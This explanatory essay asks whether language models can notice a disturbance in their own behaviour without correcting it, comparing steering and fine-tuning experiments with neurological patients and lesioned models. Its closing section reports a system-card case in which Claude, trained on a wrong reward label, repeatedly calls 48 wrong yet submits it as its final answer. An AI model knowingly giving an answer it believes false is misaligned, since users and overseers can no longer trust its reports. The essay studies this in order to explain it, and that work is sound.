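# When a language model can report that its behaviour has been disturbed but cannot correct it

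## What monitoring, control and internal perturbation mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People usually change what it writes by changing the prompt, which is the text it reads. Researchers can also alter the numbers the network computes while it runs (its activations) or the numbers it keeps from training (its weights). Either kind of change is an internal perturbation. For example, an internal perturbation can make a model talk about cooking when it is asked about tidying closets.

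Language models can sometimes report that their behaviour has been disturbed, but they may not be able to correct it. Noticing a fault and correcting it are different capacities, and neurologists have seen patients who keep one without the other, which they call a dissociation. Whether language models show the same pattern depends a good deal on what counts as noticing, reporting and correcting in a system that produces one word after another. Here, "notice" and "know" mean only that information about the deviation is present in the model and affects what it writes, whether or not the model experiences anything.

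### Where a push can enter

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. As Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), the software stores two sets of vectors for each past token, the keys and values that the attention mechanism uses. It reuses these vectors to avoid redoing the earlier computation each time. Earlier steps can therefore affect later ones by two routes, through the text and through the stored vectors. Much of the debate over what models know about themselves is about which route they used.

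Between input and output, each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer's work on token i as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from the current token and earlier ones. The MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into next-token probabilities. Because layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, anything an experimenter inserts at a middle layer remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

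Activation steering exploits this. The experimenter picks a layer and replaces the vector h there with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction that stands for some concept or behaviour and α sets the strength. One way to get v is by comparison. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt asking it to talk about some word and subtracted the average over other words, which leaves roughly what is peculiar to that word. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, took their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits activations into a very large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Each such feature is an SAE latent, and adding its direction to the stream boosts it. Neither method guarantees that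 v means what its label says. McKenzie and colleagues warn that automatically generated labels are unreliable for many latents, and Lindsey grants that a concept vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. This matters whenever someone marks a model wrong for misnaming the concept.

The formula does not specify the token positions at which the vector is added. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) includes a factor mₜ for this, so the push at position t is mₜαv, where mₜ is 1 if the vector is added at that position and 0 if it is not. McKenzie and colleagues added the vector at every token the model generated. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added it at a single position, by default the last token of the prompt.

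Adding a steering vector at one token is very different from adding it at every token. As Belitsky and colleagues describe it, a vector added at one token affects the remaining layers and later tokens, and the effects compound when the experimenter adds it again at each step. The usable strengths give an idea of how much they compound. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists a maximum steering factor of 50 for a Gemma model when only the last prompt token receives the vector, and of 3 when all tokens do; for a LLaMA model the figures are 80 and 3. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that the same vector could succeed, do nothing or ruin the output on the same example, depending on which tokens received it.

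Yet the effect of brief steering can last. Zhu and Zhu steered the model only at the final token of a prompt requesting drug synthesis instructions. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it continued to refuse without further intervention. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the steering may have altered an internal state that persists, or that the model may simply have continued from the words it had written, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

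When a model fails to correct itself, it matters whether the steering was still on. Continuous steering affects every word of the attempted correction, whereas after one-off steering the model has to overcome only the lingering effects. A model that relapses while the steering is on may have a working means of correction that the steering overpowers. This is less likely to explain the failure if the model stays off course after the steering has stopped.

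Fine-tuning perturbs a model more permanently. It continues training on a chosen set of examples and so changes the weights themselves. A cheap and common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weight matrix W alone and learns a small addition to it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, give the adapted layer as

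h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where x is the layer's input, A and B are two thin matrices that training adjusts, r is the inner dimension they share, and α is a scaling constant (not the steering strength above). Nothing switches on partway through a conversation. A steered model may have unsteered activations from earlier in the same text to serve as a baseline. A fine-tuned model has none, because every token passes through the changed weights.

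The contrast between fine-tuning and steering is sometimes blurred. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found many cases in which LoRA fine-tuning essentially adds a constant steering vector. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to models fine-tuned to write insecure code. When they replaced the new weights with a single optimised steering vector, 87 percent of the model's answers showed awareness of the habit, compared with 85 percent for the fine-tuned weights.

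### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary for separating noticing from correcting comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object level, which does the work (such as searching memory for a name), and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level changing the object level by starting, continuing or stopping an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Because speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line, they hold that the two are logically independent, though they often go together in practice. They also describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it.

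Results alone rarely show whether monitoring or control failed. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They later recalled 49 percent. They may have misjudged how well they knew the items, or judged well enough but stopped anyway.

Applying this scheme to a language model takes some care, because one network does both jobs and may contain no separate meta-level. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) proposes an "operational translation" in which the model's attempts at a problem stand for the object level, and its assessments of those attempts, together with a learned rule for acting on the assessments, stand for the meta-level. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied the scheme to 20 models, asking after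 each answer whether the model would keep or withdraw it and whether it would bet on it. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, which was 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. Showing monitoring without control requires separate evidence that the model was monitoring its answers.

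Models can also show the opposite imbalance, responding to a warning of error but not producing a reliable one themselves. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that the confidence ratings of models with 7 to 15 billion parameters did not reflect errors in their own reasoning, but the models changed course when an experimenter inserted a marker of low confidence into the text. They also backtracked when their reasoning had been sound, which lowered their accuracy. It remains open whether the models failed to detect their errors or detected them but did not express this in their ratings.

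### Three ways of finding out

A model could detect a deviation in its behaviour from the text it has written, from its activations, or from a description of its habits learned in training. These sources support quite different conclusions.

In the simplest case, the model recognises the disturbance from its own text. Asked about closets, it has written three sentences about cooking. Those sentences are now part of its input, and any competent reader could tell that they don't answer the question. Experimenters usually test for this kind of recognition by prefilling, which means placing words in the model's turn as though the model had written them. McKenzie and colleagues copied off-topic passages from a steered model into a fresh run without steering. If the model also interrupts itself in that run, the text alone was enough to cause the interruption, and there is no need to assume that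 the model sensed the steering.

Activation-based recognition means that the model uses its internal state to detect the deviation, with no clue in the visible text. To show this, an experimenter has to rule out clues in the text. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, wrote the whole first exchange of a conversation in advance, steered the model with a vector only while it processed that exchange, and removed the vector before asking about it. The model had no steered words of its own to read and was no longer being steered, so anything it knew about the steering had to come from the stored keys and values. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, kept the prompt identical across runs and added a vector at one of ten labelled positions, or at none. They took the model's answer from its scores for the first output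 token, before it had written anything it could read back.

A trained description of habits is a different sort of knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues asked fine-tuned models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", using settings from earlier work by Betley and colleagues. A correct answer describes what the model tends to do, not what is happening in it at the moment, just as a person may know that they interrupt people without noticing when they do it. Such a description could be quite accurate and still have no effect in a particular case where it would help.

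A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts probes, which output a score, with newer tools that turn activations into readable text. If a probe can tell steered runs from unsteered ones, the experimenter has shown that the activations contain information about the steering, but not that the model's later computation uses it. Zou and colleagues note that information about an injection may be present in the hidden states without appearing in the answer.

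### When a report counts as introspection

Lindsey's experiments use concept injection, which is steering with a vector for a known concept while asking the model whether it notices anything. To interpret the replies, Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet:

- Accuracy: the description has to be true. A model that claims knowledge it does not have fails.
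- Grounding: the description has to depend causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is right, but it has not inspected its architecture.
- Internality: the causal path must not run through text the model has already written. A model that infers from several sentences of its own output that it is obsessed with a topic fails.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has to register the state before or while reporting it. A model that begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love", only because the vector pushes that word, has registered nothing.

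The last of these is the hardest to establish, and Lindsey does not claim to show it directly. Instead, Lindsey asks the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes", so a "yes" that appears only under injection suggests some intermediate step.

Lindsey discusses a definition from Kammerer and Frankish, in which introspection represents a system's current states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Under that definition, a report that could never be used for control would not count as introspection, so the wording would partly settle whether introspection and control can dissociate. Lindsey's own conditions leave control out, which makes them more useful here, though they are stricter than necessary for some cases. A model that reads its own paragraph on cooking and calls it off-topic fails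 the internality condition, but it has still monitored its output in Nelson and Narens's sense. If it then keeps writing about cooking, it has also failed to control its output.

### Scoring the report and the correction together

Setting report against behaviour gives four possible outcomes, here for a model that steering has pushed from closets to cooking.

| | Behaviour corrected | Behaviour not corrected |
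|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | The model says it has strayed and returns to closets | The model says it has strayed and goes on about cooking |
| Inaccurate or missing report | The model returns to closets without a word, or while denying that it strayed | The model goes on about cooking and says that all is well |

In an inaccurate report, the model may deny that anything happened or misidentify what did. Detection (saying that something happened) and identification (saying what it was) should be scored separately, since a model may manage one and not the other. The top row also means little without unsteered runs for comparison, because a model that always reported interference would be right in every steered run.

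If a model reports a disturbance without correcting it, the reason might only be that correcting is harder than reporting. That would not explain a double dissociation, in which models also correct disturbances without reporting them. These silent corrections are hard to measure. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so their count leaves out silent corrections. They also tried a broader automatic judge, but for the responses it rated as the clearest recoveries, its average score was 8.2 out of 10, while a human reader's was 3.3.

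Reporting and correction have to be scored on the same run. Suppose a model reports accurately in 40 percent of one set of runs and corrects itself in 40 percent of another, similar set. The share of runs in which it reports but fails to correct could be anywhere from zero, if the two successes always coincide, to 40 percent, if they never do. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested detection with vectors for 121 concepts absent from training, and resistance with other vectors, on 150 factual questions and 100 harmful requests. Their design can show whether training a model to detect steering also makes it resist, but not that a model recognised the particular vector that led it to a wrong answer. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw question is better in this respect because it is about the item the model has just answered.

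Showing that a model *cannot* correct itself requires further evidence, from a run in which someone asked it to or in which it visibly tried. Otherwise, it may have left an error standing because nothing in the prompt asked for corrections, or because its answer had already ended. McKenzie and colleagues record how often a model starts over and how often its last attempt is better than its first. In one condition, they also tell the model to stop and get back on track if it notices itself straying. When they ran the same prompts without steering, their five models averaged between 88 and 92 points out of 100, so the models were well able to do the task.

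Testing whether a model recognises a disturbance from its activations conflicts with testing whether it can correct its behaviour. Zou and colleagues get clean evidence of activation-based recognition by looking at a single token, which leaves the model no room to correct anything. Over a few paragraphs, the model can also detect the disturbance by reading its own text. An experimenter who wants to test both recognition and correction has to take the report early, before the disturbance shows in the text, and then let the model go on writing under the same steering.

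## Patients who know but cannot act, and patients who act without knowing

A neurologist can give a patient an instruction, watch what the patient does, and immediately ask the patient whether it was right. The report and the performance then come from the same trial, as they should in an experiment on a steered model. Such tests are one source of the idea that people can know exactly what they should do and still not do it. The evidence for this idea is mixed, because examiners often showed that a patient knew something without showing that it was the knowledge the task required.

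### Card sorting and a patient with a frontal tumour

The usual example comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, described in *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022). Participants match each of up to 128 cards to one of four key cards, by colour, shape or number. The examiner tells them only whether each choice was correct, and changes the matching rule without warning after ten correct choices in a row. Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, gave the test to patients before and after surgeons removed part of the brain. Patients who lost tissue from the upper outer (dorsolateral) surface of the frontal lobe completed an average of 3.3 categories before surgery and 1.4 after it, and their errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2. Patients with removals from the underside of the frontal lobe and the temporal lobe barely changed, from 5.3 categories to 4.9. *Neurocomputational Nosology* adds that the dorsolateral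 patients made more perseverative errors, sticking with a rule that no longer applied.

Milner also remarked that some of these patients could state the test's requirements without using them to guide their sorting. Later writers generalised this claim. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* states that patients with prefrontal damage can explain rules accurately and then break them, and quotes an older remark that they "seem to perceive the mistakes they make" but cannot use the information.

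Card-sorting scores count categories and errors, so they don't show whether a patient knew the rule but failed to follow it. Patients' remarks during the test don't show this either. A patient who says that the answer must be colour, shape or number knows the options, and one who repeats that the last card was wrong has heard the examiner, but either may not know that the rule is now shape. To show that a patient knew the current rule and failed to follow it, the examiner would have to ask for the rule before each card and score that answer too. Without this check, a perseverating patient may not have learned the new rule.

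Failing the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test also does not show which part of the brain is damaged. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019) linked perseverative errors to damage in the right prefrontal cortex in a study of 328 patients. *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions* (Teuber, 1972) summarised Milner's results as showing greater and more lasting difficulty after tissue was removed from the left side. Damage to the temporal lobe or to structures below the cortex can also impair performance.

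A single patient in Moscow provides better evidence. Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance*, examined a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes. When asked to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once, she repeated the instruction correctly but tapped once. When asked to raise a fist when the examiner raised a finger, she raised a finger while saying that she would raise her fist. She also learned to answer "left" to "one" and "right" to "two", and did so eight times without a mistake. When she had to raise the matching hand as well, she often gave the right word but raised the wrong hand or neither. Her trouble was not simply how much she could keep in mind, since she could pick out a specified symbol from as many as twelve.

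So she knew the instruction but often did not know that she had failed to follow it. After tapping once instead of twice, she said she had tapped the correct number of times. In the fist task she usually compared her hand with the examiner's and, if the two matched, called her response correct. Yet Luria and colleagues also report that many times she recognised an error but could not correct it, and that she could tell she had made an error without being able to say clearly what it was.

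Repeating an instruction is not monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, because it gives no information about what one is doing. Only the trials on which she recognised an error and did not correct it show monitoring without control. She still had some control. She laid out a row of black and white checkers correctly once the examiners wrote "black" in black and "white" in white, and she sometimes corrected a hand position after a pointed question. Her damage was also widespread, with swelling throughout the left hemisphere, so her case is weak evidence of what the frontal lobes do on their own.

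### Goal neglect, compulsions and the anarchic hand

John Duncan and colleagues called a similar failure goal neglect. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes their definition, "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". *Binet's Error* describes their test, in which participants watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when cued. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* notes that people who neglect part of the task can still state the instructions before and after it. Duncan proposes that people turn instructions into a "task model" of limited capacity, and that complicated instructions crowd out some requirements.

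In tests of goal neglect, the examiner checks that the person knows the rule, but only before and after the task. During the task, the person may not have the neglected requirement in mind, and would then be unaware of the deviation they fail to correct. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* notes that goal neglect also occurs in the general population, not only in people with brain damage. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* (Werner-Seidler, Dahm and colleagues, 2020) studied it in 30 people with depression and 30 without.

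People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often recognise that checking a lock for the tenth time is excessive, but check it anyway. Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues measured something like this in 24 patients and 25 controls in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (2017). Participants positioned a bucket on a circle to catch particles fired from the centre, and rated how confident they were of catching the next one. The particles scattered around one direction until that direction suddenly changed. The patients' confidence followed these changes about as well as the controls' did, but they moved the bucket too readily after small misses caused only by scatter. This is stronger evidence than card sorting because participants rated their confidence and acted in the same trial. However, the study tested a laboratory game, not the compulsions themselves. Patients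 vary in how much insight they have into their compulsions, and many learn in therapy to resist them, so it would be too strong to say that they cannot stop.

The anarchic hand is the clearest of these cases. One hand makes well-formed, purposeful movements that the patient does not intend and has trouble stopping, usually after damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe or to the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres. *Right-Sided Anarchic (Alien) Hand* (Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler, 1991) followed one patient over time. Della Sala and colleagues also described a woman, G.P., whose left hand picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. Della Sala prefers "anarchic" to "alien" because these patients know that the hand is their own. There is little doubt that they are aware of the movements, since they complain about them as they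 happen. Some hold the hand down with the other one, a kind of correction that uses a part of the motor system they can still control. The nearest parallel in a language model is answer thrashing, in which Claude keeps writing an answer it has just called wrong.

Most of the evidence on the anarchic hand comes from descriptions of single patients. These show that a person can know their behaviour is disturbed and be unable to correct it, but not how often this happens or what else was wrong with these patients.

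### Checking a movement against its prediction

One explanation of why a movement feels like one's own is the comparator account. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel and look like. It then compares the prediction ŝ with the sensory result s:

e = s − ŝ

When the error e is small, the person feels that they made the movement, but when it is large, the movement seems to come from outside, as when someone else lifts their arm. Teuber had proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which a "corollary discharge" from the frontal lobes prepares the senses for the expected results of an action.

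*Abnormalities in the Awareness and Control of Action* (Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, 2000) develops the account by adding comparisons with the state that the person wants to reach, which matter for the anarchic hand. Suppose that a cup on the table triggers a grasping movement that the damaged brain fails to suppress. The motor system still issued a command, so it could still predict the movement, and the prediction would match the result. If only that match counted, the grasp should feel like the patient's own. But the result conflicts with the patient's goal. On this reading, the patient correctly detects that mismatch, but this does not stop the hand. Lindsey's test of whether Claude disowns words that an experimenter has placed in its turn raises a similar question about checking output against intention.

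The same system can correct a movement without the person noticing. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), Fourneret and Jeannerod had healthy people draw a line towards a target while a computer displaced the line they saw. The participants compensated by moving their hand to one side, but reported that it had moved more or less straight. Slachevsky, Pillon and colleagues (2001) gave patients with prefrontal damage a similar task and found that they still adjusted their movements but were less aware of doing so. Writers usually look to the frontal lobes to explain why some patients know about an error but cannot correct it, so simple accounts have trouble explaining why frontal damage can also leave patients correcting errors they don't know about.

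### Blindsight and anosognosia

Blindsight is the best-known case of acting without knowing. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves a person blind in part of the visual field, but some patients respond correctly to things they say they cannot see there. Pöppel, Held and Frost (1973) asked four injured veterans to move their eyes towards lights flashed in the blind area, and the eye movements depended to some extent on where the lights had been. Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues studied one patient, D.B., in *Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation* (1974). D.B. could reach towards targets he could not see. He could also tell a vertical line from a horizontal one, and an X from an O, if they were large enough. He thought he was guessing, and the results surprised him.

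Such patients might see faintly but be cautious about saying so. Someone who answers "no" whenever they are unsure will appear to see nothing, but will do well when made to choose between two options. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) tested this in another patient, G.Y., using a measure of sensitivity that allows for caution. G.Y. was more sensitive in the forced choice than in yes-or-no detection, by more than caution could explain. The same problem arises with language models, because training may have made them reluctant to say that anything unusual is going on inside them.

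Patients with anosognosia for paralysis deny that they are paralysed on one side of the body, most often after a stroke in the right hemisphere. They fail at both report and action, so the condition by itself is not the reverse of the anarchic hand. But some of these patients register the paralysis in a way that affects their behaviour. Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) asked seven paralysed patients who denied their condition and seven who did not to complete sentences with unrelated words. The patients in denial were disproportionately slow when the sentences were about their disability. The delay shows that the information has some effect on them, but this effect is much weaker than acting on the information would be.

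The comparator account also offers an explanation for the denial. If the patient intends to move and the brain predicts the movement, the prediction may stand in for the movement that doesn't happen. Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) placed a realistic rubber hand in view of eight paralysed patients, four of whom had anosognosia. Those four were more likely to say that the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move their own than when they had expected someone else to move it or expected no movement. Their intentions therefore affected their reports, and seeing the motionless hand did not correct them.

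### What a dissociation can prove

For both patients and models, correcting an error may simply be harder than naming it. Suppose both tasks draw on the same resource, naming an error takes 40 units of it, correcting the error takes 70, and damage leaves a patient with 50. The patient will name errors but fail to correct them, even though the damage isn't specific to correction. A single dissociation, in which a patient passes one test and fails another, cannot rule out that the failed test was harder.

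A double dissociation can rule out the explanation that correcting errors only takes more of a shared resource than naming them, because that explanation can't account for a second patient who corrects errors but fails to name them. Kolb reports a clear double dissociation in Milner's patients, who wrote down as many words as they could beginning with a given letter and also took a test of verbal memory.

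| Site of removal | Word fluency | Verbal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left frontal lobe | 35.4 | 18.9 |
| Left temporal lobe | 57.6 | 12.4 |

The frontal group did worse at producing words and the temporal group did worse at remembering them, so a difference in difficulty between the tests cannot alone explain the results.

Teuber, who called this pattern a "double dissociation of symptoms", gave a different illustration that has held up less well. Patients with right frontal removals had trouble saying which of two abstract designs they had seen more recently, but not which of two words, while patients with left frontal removals had trouble with words but not designs. In Kolb's later account, this is no longer a double dissociation, because both groups were impaired on words and only the right frontal group was impaired on pictures.

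Even a sound double dissociation proves less than people often think. It rules out a single scale of difficulty, but it does not show that the brain, or a model, has one part for noticing and another for correcting. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, point out that Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits in 1993 by damaging an artificial network to varying degrees, though the network had no separate modules.

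The clinical cases above show that a person can accurately report an error without being able to correct it, and can respond correctly without being able to give an accurate report. They do not add up to a double dissociation between awareness and control, because blindsight concerns awareness of a light or a line, while the anarchic hand concerns awareness of one's own movement, and there is no reason to expect the two to share a scale of difficulty. The closest match is between the anarchic hand and the unnoticed corrections that Fourneret and Jeannerod observed, since both involve monitoring one's own hand, but they come from different tasks and the corrections were small.

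### Damaged language models and people with aphasia

Whether any of this applies to language models depends partly on whether a disturbed model fails the way a damaged brain does. Researchers have tested this most directly with aphasia, a language impairment that commonly follows a stroke. They compared the models' errors with those of patients, but did not test whether the models notice their own errors.

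In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text, one layer at a time, and had each damaged version name pictures from a standard clinical test. They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, similar in sound, or not a word, and compared the totals with those of 278 patients. For 97.8 percent of the patients, at least one damaged version matched the patient's totals to within normal retest variation in at least six of the seven categories.

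That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose each patient's best match from 4,000 kinds of damage, each with 50 random seeds. When they drew only five kinds of damage at a time, the rate fell to 34.9 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for artificial profiles that preserved how often each category occurred but not which categories occurred together. The model also rarely said a real word that sounds like the right one. Such errors made up 8.4 percent of its answers when the most susceptible layer was damaged, but about 38 percent among the patients for whom they were the main problem.

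A model can match a patient's error totals without making those errors on the same pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) checked this with 88 patients and 175 pictures in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. For six of eight error categories, they found a moderate correlation (0.32 to 0.50) between the pictures that caused trouble for the patients and those that caused trouble for the model. They found almost none for the other two, which were sound-alike words and invented words unrelated in sound to the target. They had predicted this because the model assembles words from pieces of text and has no stage at which it works out how they sound. Leaving aside failures to answer, the patients' most common type of error on a picture was never the same as the model's.

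Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used the model's errors to predict where a patient making the same errors would have brain damage. In 67 percent of the picture-naming conditions, the prediction was closer to the lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors than to those of random patients, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.013. They had also trained the predictor on patients' errors and lesions, so it might do well with any error profile that looked human enough, whatever the source. They warn that similar errors can have different causes. A patient who says nothing may be searching for a word, while a heavily damaged model may have stopped producing usable output.

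The disagreement is sharper over free speech. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues that damage to particular components produces recognisable types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero in five small models and scored 112,426 outputs for clinical symptoms. Some kinds of damage resembled some kinds of aphasia more than others. But the models got stuck in repetition in 43.4 percent of outputs, compared with 10.9 percent of the human texts, and showed word-finding trouble in 0.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent. In a subset that speech specialists scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most probable next token may have inflated the repetition. Still, the mixture of symptoms differs enough that a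 clinical label describes a damaged model only loosely at best.

### A lesion compared with an added vector

All of those experiments damaged weights, but most evidence on self-correction in language models comes from steering. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two. The experimenters disabled attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) until a model's retelling of Cinderella resembled a chosen type of aphasia. They also steered intact models with a vector equal to the average activations on patients' transcripts minus the average activations on healthy people's transcripts.

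On other prompts, an automatic classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers, but in only 1 of 139 answers from models with disabled heads. Disabling heads harmed the models' language in general, and the particular type of aphasia was largely confined to the story used in the search. The damage was also hard to reverse by steering, and a change in the symptom did not indicate recovery. Removing the aphasia direction from the activations ended the intended type of failure in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were garbled, and removing a random direction did so nearly as often.

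One example from these experiments looks very much like knowledge without control. With 101 heads disabled, a Llama model said it knew the story of Cinderella and then produced only fragments. But the experimenters kept such stories only if the damaged model had said "yes" to knowing them, and a model may produce that one word without having access to the story. As with card sorting, the problem is that an easy question is used to test for the knowledge at issue.

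There are two further reasons not to treat a steered model as a patient with a lesion. A lesion removes something, while a steering vector adds something to an intact network, which works normally once the experimenter removes the vector. Patients also have time to adapt. Those whom Yang and colleagues matched to LLaVA had suffered their strokes almost four years earlier on average. Teuber describes monkeys that lost an ability when surgeons removed the relevant tissue all at once, but kept it when the tissue was removed in stages. A steered model has no time to adapt, so its failure to correct itself may show what happens before any compensation, not what is permanently lost.

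Electrical stimulation is a closer human parallel. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made conscious patients move a hand by applying current to the motor cortex, and recalled in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) that they would say, "I didn't do that. You did." Their brains were working, and they noticed a movement that an outside signal had caused. The parallel is imperfect because the patients could feel and see the hand move, and the current went to a small area that they did not need in order to describe the movement. When an experimenter steers a language model, by contrast, the vector enters the same residual stream from which the model computes its report, so it can distort both the behaviour and the report.

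## Claude writing an answer it has just rejected

Even without an injected vector, training can leave a model with a strong pull towards a particular wrong answer, and the pull may persist after the model has worked out the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such episodes as "answer thrashing". The model goes back and forth between two answers, often in language that suggests distress. In the transcript Anthropic published, it repeatedly objects to its own answer and then submits it.

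Anthropic found these episodes during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when its answer matches the stored answer. Claude writes out its reasoning before it responds, and most of the transcript comes from that reasoning.

### The area of a triangle

The problem was to find the area of a triangle, which Claude called S. Claude had reached the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, but Claude wrote S = 48, added a tick, and remarked that it was interesting to be getting 48. It then questioned this result, multiplied −12 by −2, and confirmed that S was 24, but still gave 48 as its "final answer".

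Claude noticed its mistake and wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Soon afterwards it complained about this again, then gave the answer as 48. It apologised for the confusion, gave 48 once more, wrote "NO" and corrected it to 24. It then wrote in capitals that it had just typed 48 again and that the answer was 24. Next it suggested that a demon had possessed it and proposed to accept 48 and move on. After switching between the two numbers again, it said it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were possessed.

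The response itself was two sentences long. The first correctly derived S = 24, and the second gave the area as 48.

Claude wrote 24 six times in the printed excerpt, including twice straight after objecting to a 48, so the pull towards 48 did not block the right answer altogether. Claude could correct a sentence, but the correction didn't carry over to the next time it stated the answer.

Claude correctly said that it kept writing 48 and that the answer was 24. Its explanation, a demon or possessed fingers, was wrong even if it was meant as a joke, and Claude did not suggest anywhere in the excerpt that it might have learned the wrong answer in training. In the terms used for steering experiments, Claude detected the disturbance but did not identify it.

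The 48 that Claude submitted is weaker evidence of a failure of control than the 48s it wrote earlier. By then Claude had said it would give up and type 48, so it may no longer have been trying to write anything else. The best evidence comes from the middle of the transcript, where Claude had settled on 24 and was clearly trying to say so, but wrote 48.

### A wrong label in training

Anthropic attributes the episode to a mistake in the training data. The problem's label, the answer stored as correct, was 48, so Claude earned a higher reward for 48 than for the correct answer, which made it more likely to give 48 again. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and suggests that the answer Claude had learned conflicted with its reasoning at the time.

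This was an unintended internal perturbation of the weights. It was unusually narrow because the bad label left Claude's arithmetic intact. Claude knew that 48 was wrong because it could check that answer against a sound calculation.

The same training may have left the protests unpenalised, or even encouraged them. Common reinforcement learning methods strengthen the whole text of a rewarded attempt. If the model argued for 24 but submitted 48, it would therefore have received the same reward as if it had submitted 48 without comment. This is a conjecture, and it would not explain why the thrashing began.

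Anthropic used two tools to test its explanation. The first, an attribution graph, maps the internal steps that led a model to one output. To make one, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, similar to SAE latents. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then trace the largest contributions backwards. Anthropic traced Claude's "48" back to a feature it labelled "say 48", which was already active while Claude was reading the problem.

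The "say 48" feature became active before Claude had written anything, so the tendency to say 48 cannot have come only from earlier slips in the text. This is what one would expect if Claude recognised the problem and recalled an answer to it. However, an attribution graph only approximates what the original network does. Researchers usually check one by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes, but Anthropic's account of the transcript mentions no such check. The case would be much stronger if suppressing "say 48" had ended the thrashing.

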